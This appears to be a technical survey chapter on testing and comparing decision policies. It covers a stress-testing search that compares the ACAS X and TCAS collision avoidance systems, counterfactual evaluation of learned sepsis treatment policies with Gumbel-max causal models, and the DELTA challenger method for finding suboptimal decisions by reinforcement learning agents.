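Lee and colleagues drew 2,700 starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar records. For each start, the search made 3,000 attempts of up to 50 seconds. After N visits to a point in the search, the algorithm could have tried only about 0.5 × N^0.85 different seeds there, or 25 after 100 visits. This limit made it return to promising seeds instead of always trying new ones.

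Each of the 2,700 starts took three hours on one processor, or 8,100 processor-hours in total. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring scenarios from each start. Of these 27,000 scenarios, 28 had a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and those 28 came from only 10 starts.

In one of these encounters, ACAS X gave instructions and TCAS gave none:

1. At around 35,000 feet, one aircraft is descending and the other climbing, each at more than 70 feet per second, towards each other's altitude.
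2. Eight seconds in, one aircraft, which had been turning away, begins to turn towards the other.
3. Shortly afterwards, ACAS X tells both pilots to level off.
4. The aircraft are moving too fast to level off in time, and they pass through each other's altitude while still far enough apart horizontally.
5. ACAS X then strengthens its original instructions. The aircraft that was descending must climb, and the one that was climbing must descend.
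6. These instructions bring the aircraft back towards the same altitude, and a near collision follows at 40 seconds.

The pilots' delay explains much of this. At 70 feet per second, each aircraft covers 350 feet in the five seconds before its pilot reacts. If it then levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, it covers about another 300 feet. The two aircraft therefore close about 1,300 feet of vertical distance after the instruction to level off. In the TCAS copy, they carry on and pass safely.

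The other two encounters that Lee and colleagues describe in detail have a different pattern. In one, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. In the other, two aircraft turn more and more tightly towards each other. TCAS resolves both by alerting the pilots earlier. ACAS X often waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time when an aircraft suddenly turns or is climbing fast. This explanation is more useful to a developer than the number of cases because it identifies a trade-off that the designers can adjust.

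A longer 2020 article by Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with random sampling on ACAS X alone, using 100 starts and equal computing time. Random sampling found no near collisions, while the tree search found more as its computing time increased. They did not report the same comparison for the search with two systems, so it is less clear how much the tree search improved on random testing there. That search made 8.1 million attempts from 2,700 starts and found nothing from 2,690 of them. Random testing might have been more competitive with a new start for each attempt. A predictor like the one Uesato and colleagues used could also have helped by selecting promising starts.

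### Why these failures do not make ACAS X worse

In the encounter at 35,000 feet, ACAS X appears to steer two aircraft into each other, while TCAS does nothing and they pass safely. A viewer who saw a clip of it would probably choose TCAS. But the search targeted only cases of this kind, and would not have returned any encounter in which TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded.

Lee and colleagues later ran the search in the opposite direction, with the same settings and number of starts, and found 39 near collisions with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. These came from 22 of the starts, compared with 10 in the first search. Comparing starts is better than comparing scenarios because several scenarios from one start may be nearly identical. If each successful start were equally likely to come from either search, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

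One TCAS failure is almost a mirror image of the ACAS X failure. Two aircraft approach nearly head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gives its first instructions just as they cross. Following these instructions brings the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reverses the instructions, but the pilots respond late, so the aircraft cross twice more and nearly collide on the third crossing. ACAS X avoids the near collision by giving its instructions slightly earlier and not changing them.

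Even a search in both directions can't measure how often each system fails. For that, the 2020 article reports evaluations on large sets of simulated encounters:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, first set | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, second set | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, third set | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |
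| Aircraft receiving alerts in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Encounters with a crossing in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversed instructions | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The first set contains nearly 6 million encounters from the same traffic model that supplied the starts for the search. Encounters in which both systems fail add equally to both rates, so the gap between the rates comes only from encounters in which one system fails:

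P(only TCAS fails) − P(only ACAS X fails) = P(TCAS fails) − P(ACAS X fails)

In the first set, the right-hand side is 4.4 per 100,000, so encounters in which only TCAS fails are more common by that amount than encounters in which only ACAS X fails. Finding more ACAS X failures through a search would teach the developers more about the system's weaknesses, but it would not change this difference.

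Lee and colleagues judged that all 28 scenarios were rare in actual operation. Their traffic model gives the encounter at 35,000 feet a density of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. This density depends on the units of the model's continuous quantities, so it can only help to rank scenarios and is not a probability. The case of the aircraft that turns while climbing has a far higher density, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, but Lee and colleagues considered that combination very rare in operation too. Their judgement therefore rests partly on knowledge of how pilots fly.

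The failures were still worth finding. Designers could make the system alert earlier when aircraft are climbing or descending fast, but this would bring back some of the unnecessary alerts ACAS X had eliminated. To decide whether the change is worthwhile, they need to know how the failures happen and how common the situations are.

### Where ACAS X stands

RTCA, the US aviation standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. According to Katz and colleagues, both systems were accepted international standards by 2025, and the Federal Aviation Administration had a technical standard for manufacturers of the ACAS X version that replaces TCAS on large aircraft. The rules still required TCAS, including on US turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats.

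Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives, so aircraft with different systems will meet. Both systems coordinate by having the aircraft that chooses first tell the other not to climb or not to descend. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, however, both aircraft always had the same system, so their searches could not find a near collision that happens only when an aircraft with ACAS X meets one with TCAS.

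## Comparing a learned policy with recorded sepsis treatment

Lee and colleagues could compare two collision avoidance systems by simulating the same encounter with each. Hospital records contain only the results of the treatment doctors gave, so when a learned policy recommends a different treatment, they don't show how the patient would have responded to it. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) estimates how each recorded case would have ended under the learned policy. Doctors can then review the patients whose outcomes would probably have changed the most.

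Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Treatments include antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In a comment on a recent study, the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025) describes a learned rule for when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. The rule recommended it earlier and more often than doctors gave it. Patients whose treatment closely matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. But these patients may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their survival, and an average doesn't show which patients would have done worse under the rule.

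### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Estimating the return of one policy from episodes that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. One standard method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. An episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

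where each term is the probability that a policy takes the recorded action a in state s. The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded returns. If the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, an episode in which the doctors departed from it even once has a weight of zero. Suppose the doctors' action matches the policy's 80% of the time, independently at each of 20 steps. Only about 12 episodes in 1,000 then count, so the estimate depends on a dozen patients.

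Another method, model-based evaluation, estimates the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process from the records, then simulates new patients under the new policy. This method uses every episode, but *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, warns that learned transition models can fail catastrophically in situations the data do not cover.

Both methods produce a single average, which a doctor cannot check against any patient's chart.

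### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A patient's next state depends on the current state, the treatment and chance factors that the records do not contain. A structural causal model expresses this as a fixed rule:

next state = f(state, action, U)

U stands for all the chance factors at that step, so nothing is random once U is fixed. A Markov decision process gives only the probability of each next state, whereas a causal model also gives the next state that each action leads to for a particular U.

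Estimating a counterfactual, or what would have happened under different treatment, takes three steps:

1. Infer which values of U are consistent with what happened to the patient.
2. Replace the doctors' policy with the learned one.
3. Replay the episode from the same starting state with those values of U.

Suppose 70% of patients recover without a drug and 90% recover with it. In one simple causal model, each patient has a random number U between 0 and 1, and recovers if U is below 0.7 without the drug or below 0.9 with it. A patient who did not get the drug and did not recover must have a U of at least 0.7. The probability that this patient would have recovered with the drug is therefore 0.2/0.3, or 67%. A fresh simulation would give 90%, because it ignores the evidence that this patient was harder to treat than most.

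The replay serves the same purpose as the shared random seeds in the aircraft search, but the hospital data has no recorded seeds, so the method has to infer the randomness.

As in that search, the two versions are identical until the policies first choose different actions. If a patient died and the learned policy agrees with the doctors at every step, the replay also ends in death, so a death caused by bad luck cannot be mistaken for the result of bad treatment.

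### Dividing the average difference among patients

The replays divide the difference between two policies' average returns into one difference for each recorded episode. For patients with the same first observation o, such as the same vital signs on arrival:

E_new[R | o] − E_old[R | o] = E_τ[ E_U[R(τ_new(U))] − R(τ) ]

Here τ is a recorded episode with return R(τ), and τ_new(U) is its replay under the new policy. The inner average, E_U, is over the values of U consistent with the record, and the outer average, E_τ, is over the recorded episodes that began with o.

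The equation holds because the chance factors do not depend on the policy. The new policy's average return is therefore an average over all possible values of U. Grouping those values by the episode each would have produced under the old policy does not change the average.

The table shows four invented patients, with a return of 1 for discharge and −1 for death.

| Patient | Actual return | Average return of the replays | Difference |
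|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| D | −1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The new policy would probably have saved B and killed C, so a doctor should start with those two charts. The average difference of only 0.1 could make the two policies seem nearly equivalent. The performance difference lemma in the previous section divides a gap in return among states. Dividing it among patients is more useful here because each patient has a chart with information the model lacks.

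### Two models that fit the same data

To replay an episode, someone has to choose the function f, and the data cannot settle that choice. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this with a single decision that has four possible outcomes:

| Treatment | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A line from 0 to 1 can be divided into one stretch per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability. U is a random point on the line, and the stretch it falls in determines the outcome. Causal model X arranges the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and causal model Y arranges them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Both models reproduce every percentage in the table, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

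Suppose a patient had outcome 2 under the actual treatment, so that U must lie between 0.25 and 0.5 in both models. Under the alternative treatment, outcome 1 disappears and outcome 2 moves down to the range from 0 to 0.25. The range from 0.25 to 0.5 then belongs to outcome 3 in model X, but to outcome 4 in model Y, where outcome 4 covers everything from 0.25 to 0.75. The patient would therefore certainly have had outcome 3 in model X and outcome 4 in model Y.

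If outcome 3 is death and outcome 4 is discharge, the models make opposite predictions about this patient, even though they predict the same average outcome for each treatment. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. A developer who switched from one model to the other would get the same average difference between the policies but might direct doctors to different patients' charts.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

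Oberst and Sontag consider model X's answer unintuitive. The alternative treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so there is no obvious reason for it to move a patient from outcome 2 to outcome 3. They propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules this out. Let p be the probabilities under the actual treatment and p′ those under the alternative. If outcome i happened, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

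p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

In the example, the ratios for the four outcomes are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. A patient with outcome 2 could have kept it or moved to outcome 4, but not to outcome 1 or 3.

When there are only two outcomes, stability implies an older assumption called monotonicity. If a drug raises the overall survival rate, monotonicity means it never kills a patient who would have survived without it. This determines a single answer, such as the 67% in the earlier example. With more outcomes, stability narrows the range of answers but can leave many possible.

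To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max model, which gives every outcome a random score and selects the highest:

outcome = the j with the highest log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Each uⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1, which makes gⱼ a draw from the Gumbel distribution. This selects every outcome with exactly the right probability. To sample a counterfactual outcome:

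1. Draw a value of g for every possible outcome.
2. Add each one to the log of that outcome's probability under the actual treatment.
3. If the outcome that really happened does not have the highest score, discard the values and draw again.
4. Add the values that pass this test to the logs of the probabilities under the alternative treatment. The outcome with the highest new score is the counterfactual outcome.

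To simulate a whole episode, the procedure uses each counterfactual outcome as the next state and repeats. A faster version draws the highest score first and then draws the others below it, so it discards no draws.

The model satisfies stability because the values of g are the same under both treatments. An outcome that scored lower under the actual treatment can replace the observed outcome under the alternative only if its log probability rises by more than the observed outcome's.

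For the patient with outcome 2, the Gumbel-max model gives a 77% chance that the alternative treatment would have made no difference and a 23% chance that it would have led to outcome 4. Model Y also satisfies stability for these two treatments, but it makes outcome 4 certain. Oberst and Sontag left open whether any other model could satisfy stability in general, and Haugh and Singal (2022) proved in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that at least one other does. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), the Gumbel-max model is unique under a further assumption about how the random scores arise, but hospital records cannot confirm that assumption either.

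Stability can also permit answers that a doctor would reject. In an example from Haugh and Singal, 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome, 30% an intermediate one and 50% the best. With treatment, the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. For an untreated patient who had the intermediate outcome, stability allows the bad outcome under treatment, because the ratio of treated to untreated probability is 1 for the bad outcome and only 0.67 for the intermediate one. The Gumbel-max model gives this harm a probability of about 6%, even if doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. Such knowledge has to be added to the causal model as a separate constraint.

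### The simulated sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulator, where they could measure how well the learned policy actually performed. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At every step, the policy can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. A patient goes home, for a reward of 1, when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient dies, for a reward of −1, when at least three signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

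The simulated doctors followed a policy calculated with full knowledge of the simulator, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. They then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated a Markov decision process from the remaining data and calculated the best policy for it. In the estimated process, any action never recorded in a given state led to death, so the learned policy avoided such actions.

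They repeated the whole procedure 100 times, both with and without hiding the two variables. The table shows the average rewards.

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy, actual reward | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, model-based evaluation | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, actual reward | −0.27 | −0.19 |

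With the two variables hidden, both methods predicted that the learned policy would do much better than the doctors, but under it more patients died than were discharged. A careful analyst might have distrusted the importance sampling result because 95% of its estimates were spread widely, between −0.42 and 0.99. The model-based estimates ranged only from 0.57 to 0.96, so an analyst would have had less reason to doubt them.

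The last column suggests that the missing variables were only part of the problem, because the learned policy was still far worse than the doctors when it had all the information. The full simulator has 1,440 states and eight combinations of treatments, too many for 1,000 short episodes to cover well.

For each recorded patient, Oberst and Sontag then sampled five replays under the learned policy. The average over these replays was about as optimistic as the model-based estimate, as expected, since both used the same estimated transition probabilities. The individual replays were more useful. The researchers sorted patients into nine groups by their actual outcome (death, discharge or neither) and most common outcome in the replays. About 10% of patients had died but would supposedly have been discharged under the learned policy.

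They examined one of these patients in detail. The patient's glucose was dangerously low at several points, when the learned policy would have stopped treatment, yet all five replays still ended in discharge. The estimated process did not include glucose. In most recorded cases where the other three signs were normal, patients went home once treatment stopped, so the process gave this patient a high chance of discharge too. A doctor with the full chart would notice the low glucose and realise the prediction was wrong.

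The example makes a good case for reading the charts, but the evidence is limited. Oberst and Sontag created the flaw themselves and involved no doctors. They did not report how many of the other flagged patients would have exposed the flaw, or compare their selection with a random sample of charts.

The replays can also miss the patients who matter most. The estimated process underestimates the risk of stopping treatment, so it may predict discharge for a patient who would have died under the learned policy. If the doctors discharged that patient, the replayed outcome matches the recorded one and the case is not flagged.

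### Checking the predictions against charts

The main objection to the method is that data cannot confirm the causal model behind the replays. Even an unlimited randomised trial would show only how often each treatment works, not how the same patient would have responded to both. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) suggests choosing a model by a measurable criterion, such as how little its estimates of a treatment's effect vary. The chosen model's estimates would vary less, but they could still be wrong.

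Oberst and Sontag argue that a replay should prompt a doctor to review a case, not serve as proof of what would have happened. If the causal model is wrong, doctors may waste time on uninformative charts or miss important ones, but they still judge each case themselves. Their review can catch the model's error only if the chart contains information the model lacks. If nobody had measured the patient's glucose, the replay would have looked reasonable.

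In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) tried expert review on real records. They used 20,090 intensive care admissions to rebuild a well-known sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They then looked for states in which the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment, and for starting states in which it predicted far better outcomes than patients actually had. Their predictions came from fresh simulations, so they did not need the Gumbel-max assumption. To limit the effect of chance, they averaged the difference in outcomes over all patients with the same starting state.

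One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. The most common treatment for patients in the same state was 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors, but the policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor. In the training records, only six patients in that state received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 survived. If both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, so the records provided almost no evidence for the policy's recommendation.

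Another patient died of respiratory failure after doctors found advanced lung cancer. All five simulations predicted that the patient would be alive after 90 days under the learned policy. But the policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors, and it was clear from the notes that neither could have treated the cancer.

These two cases led Ji and colleagues to check the whole dataset. Patients were still on vasopressors at the end of 52.8% of the simulated stays that led to discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs first. Ji and colleagues also found that the estimated process discharged patients too early, partly because the researchers who prepared the data had cut off long stays after 20 steps and treated the cut-off as the end of the stay.

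This is stronger evidence for expert review than the simulated experiment, because nobody had planted the flaws. It does not establish that the benefits of counterfactual replays justify the extra assumption they require, since simpler simulations were enough to find these problems. Replays should help most when chance strongly affects individual outcomes, but a direct comparison would need doctors to review charts selected by both methods.

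### Reporting a range instead of one answer

The more recent *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) considers many causal models instead of one. It derives formulas for the lowest and highest probability of each counterfactual outcome across all causal models that fit a Markov decision process and satisfy the paper's assumptions. Earlier methods for finding these bounds had to solve an optimisation problem that grew exponentially with the number of states and actions.

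With no assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In the four-outcome example, the alternative treatment could have led to outcome 2, 3 or 4 with any probability from 0 to 100%. Lally and colleagues therefore require stability and add a condition that they call counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

- An outcome that happened cannot become less likely in the replay than it normally is under the alternative treatment.
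- An outcome that could have happened but did not cannot become more likely than it normally is.

Under these conditions, the patient would have kept outcome 2 with a probability of 50% to 100% and had outcome 4 with a probability of 0% to 50%. The Gumbel-max answer of 23% for outcome 4 is within its range. Model Y's answer of 100% is too high, because outcome 4 was possible under the actual treatment and did not happen, so its probability cannot exceed the usual 50%.

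The Gumbel-max model can also break the new condition. In a small example from the paper, the model raises the probability of an outcome from 60% to 65% even though the outcome could have happened and did not. The new formulas give 60%. Whether the condition is reasonable in a given hospital is again a medical question, and the paper includes versions of the formulas without it.

A range of predictions from different causal models would help doctors decide which charts to read first. If a patient would probably have survived under every model, the prediction does not depend on the choice among them. If the predictions range from almost certain death to almost certain survival, doctors should know that the result of a single replay depends mostly on the chosen model.

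Lally and colleagues used their ranges to find the policy with the best worst-case return for each recorded episode. On 100 episodes from the sepsis simulator, with a different reward scale, this policy averaged a worst-case return of 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy based on the Gumbel-max model. The method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return, so the direction of this result is guaranteed, but the size of the gap indicates how much a developer could lose by relying on one causal model. A cautious policy can also give up some average performance. On one sepsis episode that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

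Those formulas assume the transition probabilities are known exactly, but a hospital has to estimate them from a limited number of patients. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives each probability a confidence interval and widens the ranges to cover it. The table shows the average range for a policy's return in a small grid task, where the true average was 333.

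| Source of the transition probabilities | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range, but even exact probabilities leave a gap of 138 because many causal models still fit them. The sepsis test used 100,000 simulated episodes, about five times the number of admissions available to Ji and colleagues, so ranges based on real records could be considerably wider.

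The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of recorded actions that must change to guarantee a chosen average return. In one grid episode that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. A doctor could check a list of one or two decisions to reconsider much more easily than an entire stay.

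Ranges can also matter for a hospital that only wants to know how many patients a new treatment would harm. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) describes two models of patients that make the same predictions about each treatment's outcomes. Switching treatments would give a third of patients in one model a bad outcome they would otherwise have avoided, but none in the other. The paper also derives tighter limits on this share by requiring each patient to respond consistently across all the states that either treatment could lead to. On two public simulators, one of them for sepsis, this requirement did not improve on simpler limits, so its practical value is still uncertain.

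### Allowing for information missing from the records

A range over causal models would not have corrected the flaw in Oberst and Sontag's experiment, because the 2025 formulas assume that the records contain every variable that affects both treatment and outcome. If glucose is missing from the records, the formulas can produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing variables by separating a lasting hidden factor, such as diabetes, from randomness that arises anew each time, such as small differences in how staff give a treatment. The replay keeps the hidden factor the same but redraws the randomness when the state or action differs from the record, because what happened under one treatment provides no information about the randomness under another.

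The method limits how strongly the hidden factor can change the odds of each next state. To set the limit, the researchers removed each recorded vital sign in turn and measured how much the odds changed. They then assumed the hidden factor affects the odds no more than the most influential vital sign does, and chose the policy with the best worst-case return.

The test used the same sepsis simulator with diabetes status hidden, and included ten episodes from diabetic patients and ten from other patients. Rewards ranged from −10 to 10.

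| Patients | Predicted gain over the recorded treatment | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Not diabetic | −0.5 | 5.0 |

On average, the predictions were too low, which is a safer error than the overestimates in Oberst and Sontag's experiment. But results varied widely between the 20 episodes, and the test was easier than Oberst and Sontag's. It used the simulator's exact probabilities, averaged over diabetic and non-diabetic patients, rather than estimates from records. The policy also had access to glucose, the vital sign whose absence had led their learned policy to stop treatment too soon.

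## Training a challenger to find an agent's weak decisions

All the comparisons so far began with two policies, even if one existed only in a user's question or in hospital records, but a developer often has just one finished agent. Without a second agent, wasteful decisions are hard to recognise, though crashes are easy. If a delivery robot takes 130 seconds to reach a door, the developer can't tell whether that is slow without knowing how fast a robot could get there, and for most tasks nobody knows the best possible return.

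In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose DELTA, a method that uses the records of an agent's safety tests to train a second agent, called a challenger. The challenger's better results expose weak decisions by the first agent. This is faster than training more agents from scratch for comparison, which can take weeks for a large system.

### From safety logs to a challenger

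DELTA has three stages:

1. A safety test runs the agent from many starting states to look for crashes, falls and other failures. It records every state, action and reward.
2. The challenger learns from these records alone, without any practice in the simulator. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.
3. A search runs both agents from the same starting states and reports an "optimality bug" wherever

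R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

R is the return, and δ is the smallest lead that counts as a bug. He et al. set δ to 0 in all their experiments, so a lead of any size counted.

The method needs no access to the agent's Q-values, so it also works for a finished product. It assumes the agent and the simulator are deterministic, so one run from each start is enough.

Learning from fixed records is difficult because the Q-value of an action that the records don't contain is a guess. An agent that picks the highest Q-value tends to pick actions whose values are too high, and without practice it never discovers the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, which only one of them had collected. The other did far worse. He and colleagues tried three training methods for the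 challenger:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues developed, considers only actions similar to the recorded ones and takes the one with the highest Q-value.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the records.

He and colleagues explain that a challenger can beat the agent it learned from by joining good parts of different trajectories. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same state, so its records never contain two actions to choose between for any one state. Any improvement must therefore come from comparing states that are similar but not identical. For example, a car in a valley might need 130 steps to get out when it goes left first from position −0.50, but only 126 when it goes right first from −0.51. The challenger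 could learn to go right from both positions.

### How the search chooses starting states

The search begins with a pool of random starting states and then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It picks a start from the pool. The probability of picking a start is proportional to a score called its energy.
2. It changes the start slightly, for example by moving the car a little.
3. It runs both agents from the new start and reports a bug if the challenger earns more.
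4. It adds the new start to the pool if the start is more novel than the pool's average, if the challenger earned more, or if the two agents' paths overlapped less than average.

The energy combines three scores, with weights α, β and λ:

E = αD + βA + λ(1 − I)

D measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output for the states the agent has visited. The second network makes larger errors in unfamiliar regions. D is its average squared error over the agent's trajectory.

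A measures the reward gap:

A = e^(R(challenger) − R(agent))

It is 1 for a tie, above 1 if the challenger earns more, and between 0 and 1 if it earns less.

I measures how much the agents' paths overlap. Random planes divide the possible states into regions, and I is the share of the original agent's regions that the challenger also visits. He and colleagues call this score "inconsistency", although it rises as the agents behave more alike. The energy formula uses 1 − I, so the search favours starts from which the agents' paths diverge. Using I itself, as the name might suggest, would favour starts from which the paths overlap.

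Suppose the car in the valley loses one point per step, and that the original agent needs 130 steps from a certain start while the challenger needs 126. The other numbers in the table are also invented, and all three weights are 1.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, D | average squared error | 0.02 |
| Reward gap, A | e^(−126 + 130) = e⁴ | 54.60 |
| Overlap, I | 15 of the agent's 20 regions | 0.75 |
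| Energy, E | 0.02 + 54.60 + 0.25 | 54.87 |

The reward gap accounts for 99.5% of the energy. If the challenger had won by ten steps, A would be about 22,000, and the search would pick this start 400 times as often. The problem is worse in tasks with larger rewards. A lead of 100 points gives an A of about 3 × 10⁴³, and a lead of 710 points makes A too large to store as a standard double-precision number.

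Dividing the gap by a typical spread of returns before taking the exponential would prevent this. He and colleagues don't describe any such rescaling or give the values of the weights, though their code may handle large gaps another way.

### Results on five control tasks

He and colleagues tested DELTA on five standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 points. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a jointed pendulum has to swing up to a target height. The agent loses a point for each step in MountainCar and Acrobot. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, and in Walker2D, a two-legged robot has to do the same.

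The researchers ran the safety test five times for each task and trained a challenger with each method on each set of records, for a total of 75 challengers. Each search lasted two hours. The table shows average returns and the average number of bugs per search.

| Task | Original agent's return | BC: return / bugs | BCQ: return / bugs | CQL: return / bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 497.1 / 79 | 496.0 / 106 | 499.8 / 84 |
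| MountainCar | −129.8 | −129.0 / 1,243 | −128.2 / 3,752 | −126.6 / 2,144 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −83.7 / 2,900 | −84.2 / 5,450 | −83.3 / 4,811 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,173 / 1,232 | 3,204 / 1,739 | 3,174 / 875 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 3,961 / 1,251 | 4,004 / 1,543 | 3,997 / 779 |

The challengers performed about as well as the original agents and took much less time to train. BCQ challengers helped find the most bugs in every task, with an average of 2,518.

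He and colleagues then kept the BCQ challengers but replaced DELTA's search for starting states with three existing tools, CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and GMT. DELTA's search found 34% to 91% more bugs than the best of these tools in each task, and 50.2% more on average. DELTA had a built-in advantage because the other tools look for crashes rather than reward gaps.

A comparison with randomly chosen starts would have been more informative. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran several crash-finding tools and random testing for 12 hours each in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. On a simulated two-legged robot, random testing found 8,026 distinct crashes, while CureFuzz, which DELTA uses for its safety tests, found 1,000. Random testing was faster and ran five times as many tests. In MountainCar, a larger share of CureFuzz's tests ended in a crash, but random testing found over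 five times as many crashes because it ran seven times as many tests.

Elaborate ways of guiding the search for faults can also fail to help. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found that MDPFuzz usually detected more faults without its main feature, a model that steers the search towards unfamiliar behaviour.

DELTA's three scores all seem to help. When He and colleagues removed each in turn, the search found fewer bugs in every task. Removing the reward gap caused the largest drop in four of the five tasks, including a fall from 5,450 to 2,238 in Acrobot. In Hopper, however, the search found 1,410 bugs without the reward gap and 1,419 without the overlap score, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Novelty mattered most for variety in CartPole, where the bugs covered 81 cells of a grid of starting states with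 the novelty score and 39 without it.

If the exponential swamped the other scores, removing novelty or overlap from the energy should have made little difference, but in Acrobot removing either one cut the number of bugs by about half. The code may rescale the gap, or the reduced versions may also have dropped the score from the rule for adding starts to the pool, which doesn't depend on the energy.

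### Repairing the agent

The best evidence that DELTA is useful comes from repairing the agent. He and colleagues collected every trajectory in which the challenger had beaten the original agent, and trained the agent further on them with CQL. They then reran the starts that had led to failures in the original safety tests, and ran a new safety test.

| Task | Average return, before / after | Failures on known starts, before / after | Failures in the new safety test |
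|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 / 500 | 77 / 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 / −125.4 | 167 / 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 / −75.2 | 1,184 / 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 3,162 / 3,247 | 154 / 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 / 4,399 | 252 / 6 | 105 |

The average return rose in all five tasks, most clearly in Walker2D. The new safety tests measure the repairs more realistically than the known starts do. In Hopper, failures fell by 74% on the known starts but by only 31% in the new test.

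The study doesn't separate the effect of the bugs from the effect of extra training. Training the agent further with CQL on the original safety records would be a suitable control. The CQL challengers, which learned from those records alone, reached 499.8 in CartPole and −126.6 in MountainCar, close to the repaired agents' scores. In Acrobot and Walker2D, the repaired agents did much better than the CQL challengers, so the winning trajectories probably helped there.

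The new safety test used CureFuzz again, but Kang and colleagues show why a different tool is a better check. They retrained a walking agent on crashes that CureFuzz had found, and random testing then found 48% more crashes than it had before the retraining. DELTA's repairs may be safer because DELTA trains on a challenger's successes rather than the agent's failures. Checking this with a round of random tests would take little effort.

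### What a count of bugs means

In a deterministic simulator, every bug proves that the agent could have earned more from that start, which is useful to a developer who wants examples to study. But almost any agent falls short of the best possible return from almost every start, even if only by one step, so the number of bugs doesn't show that the agent is worse than the challenger.

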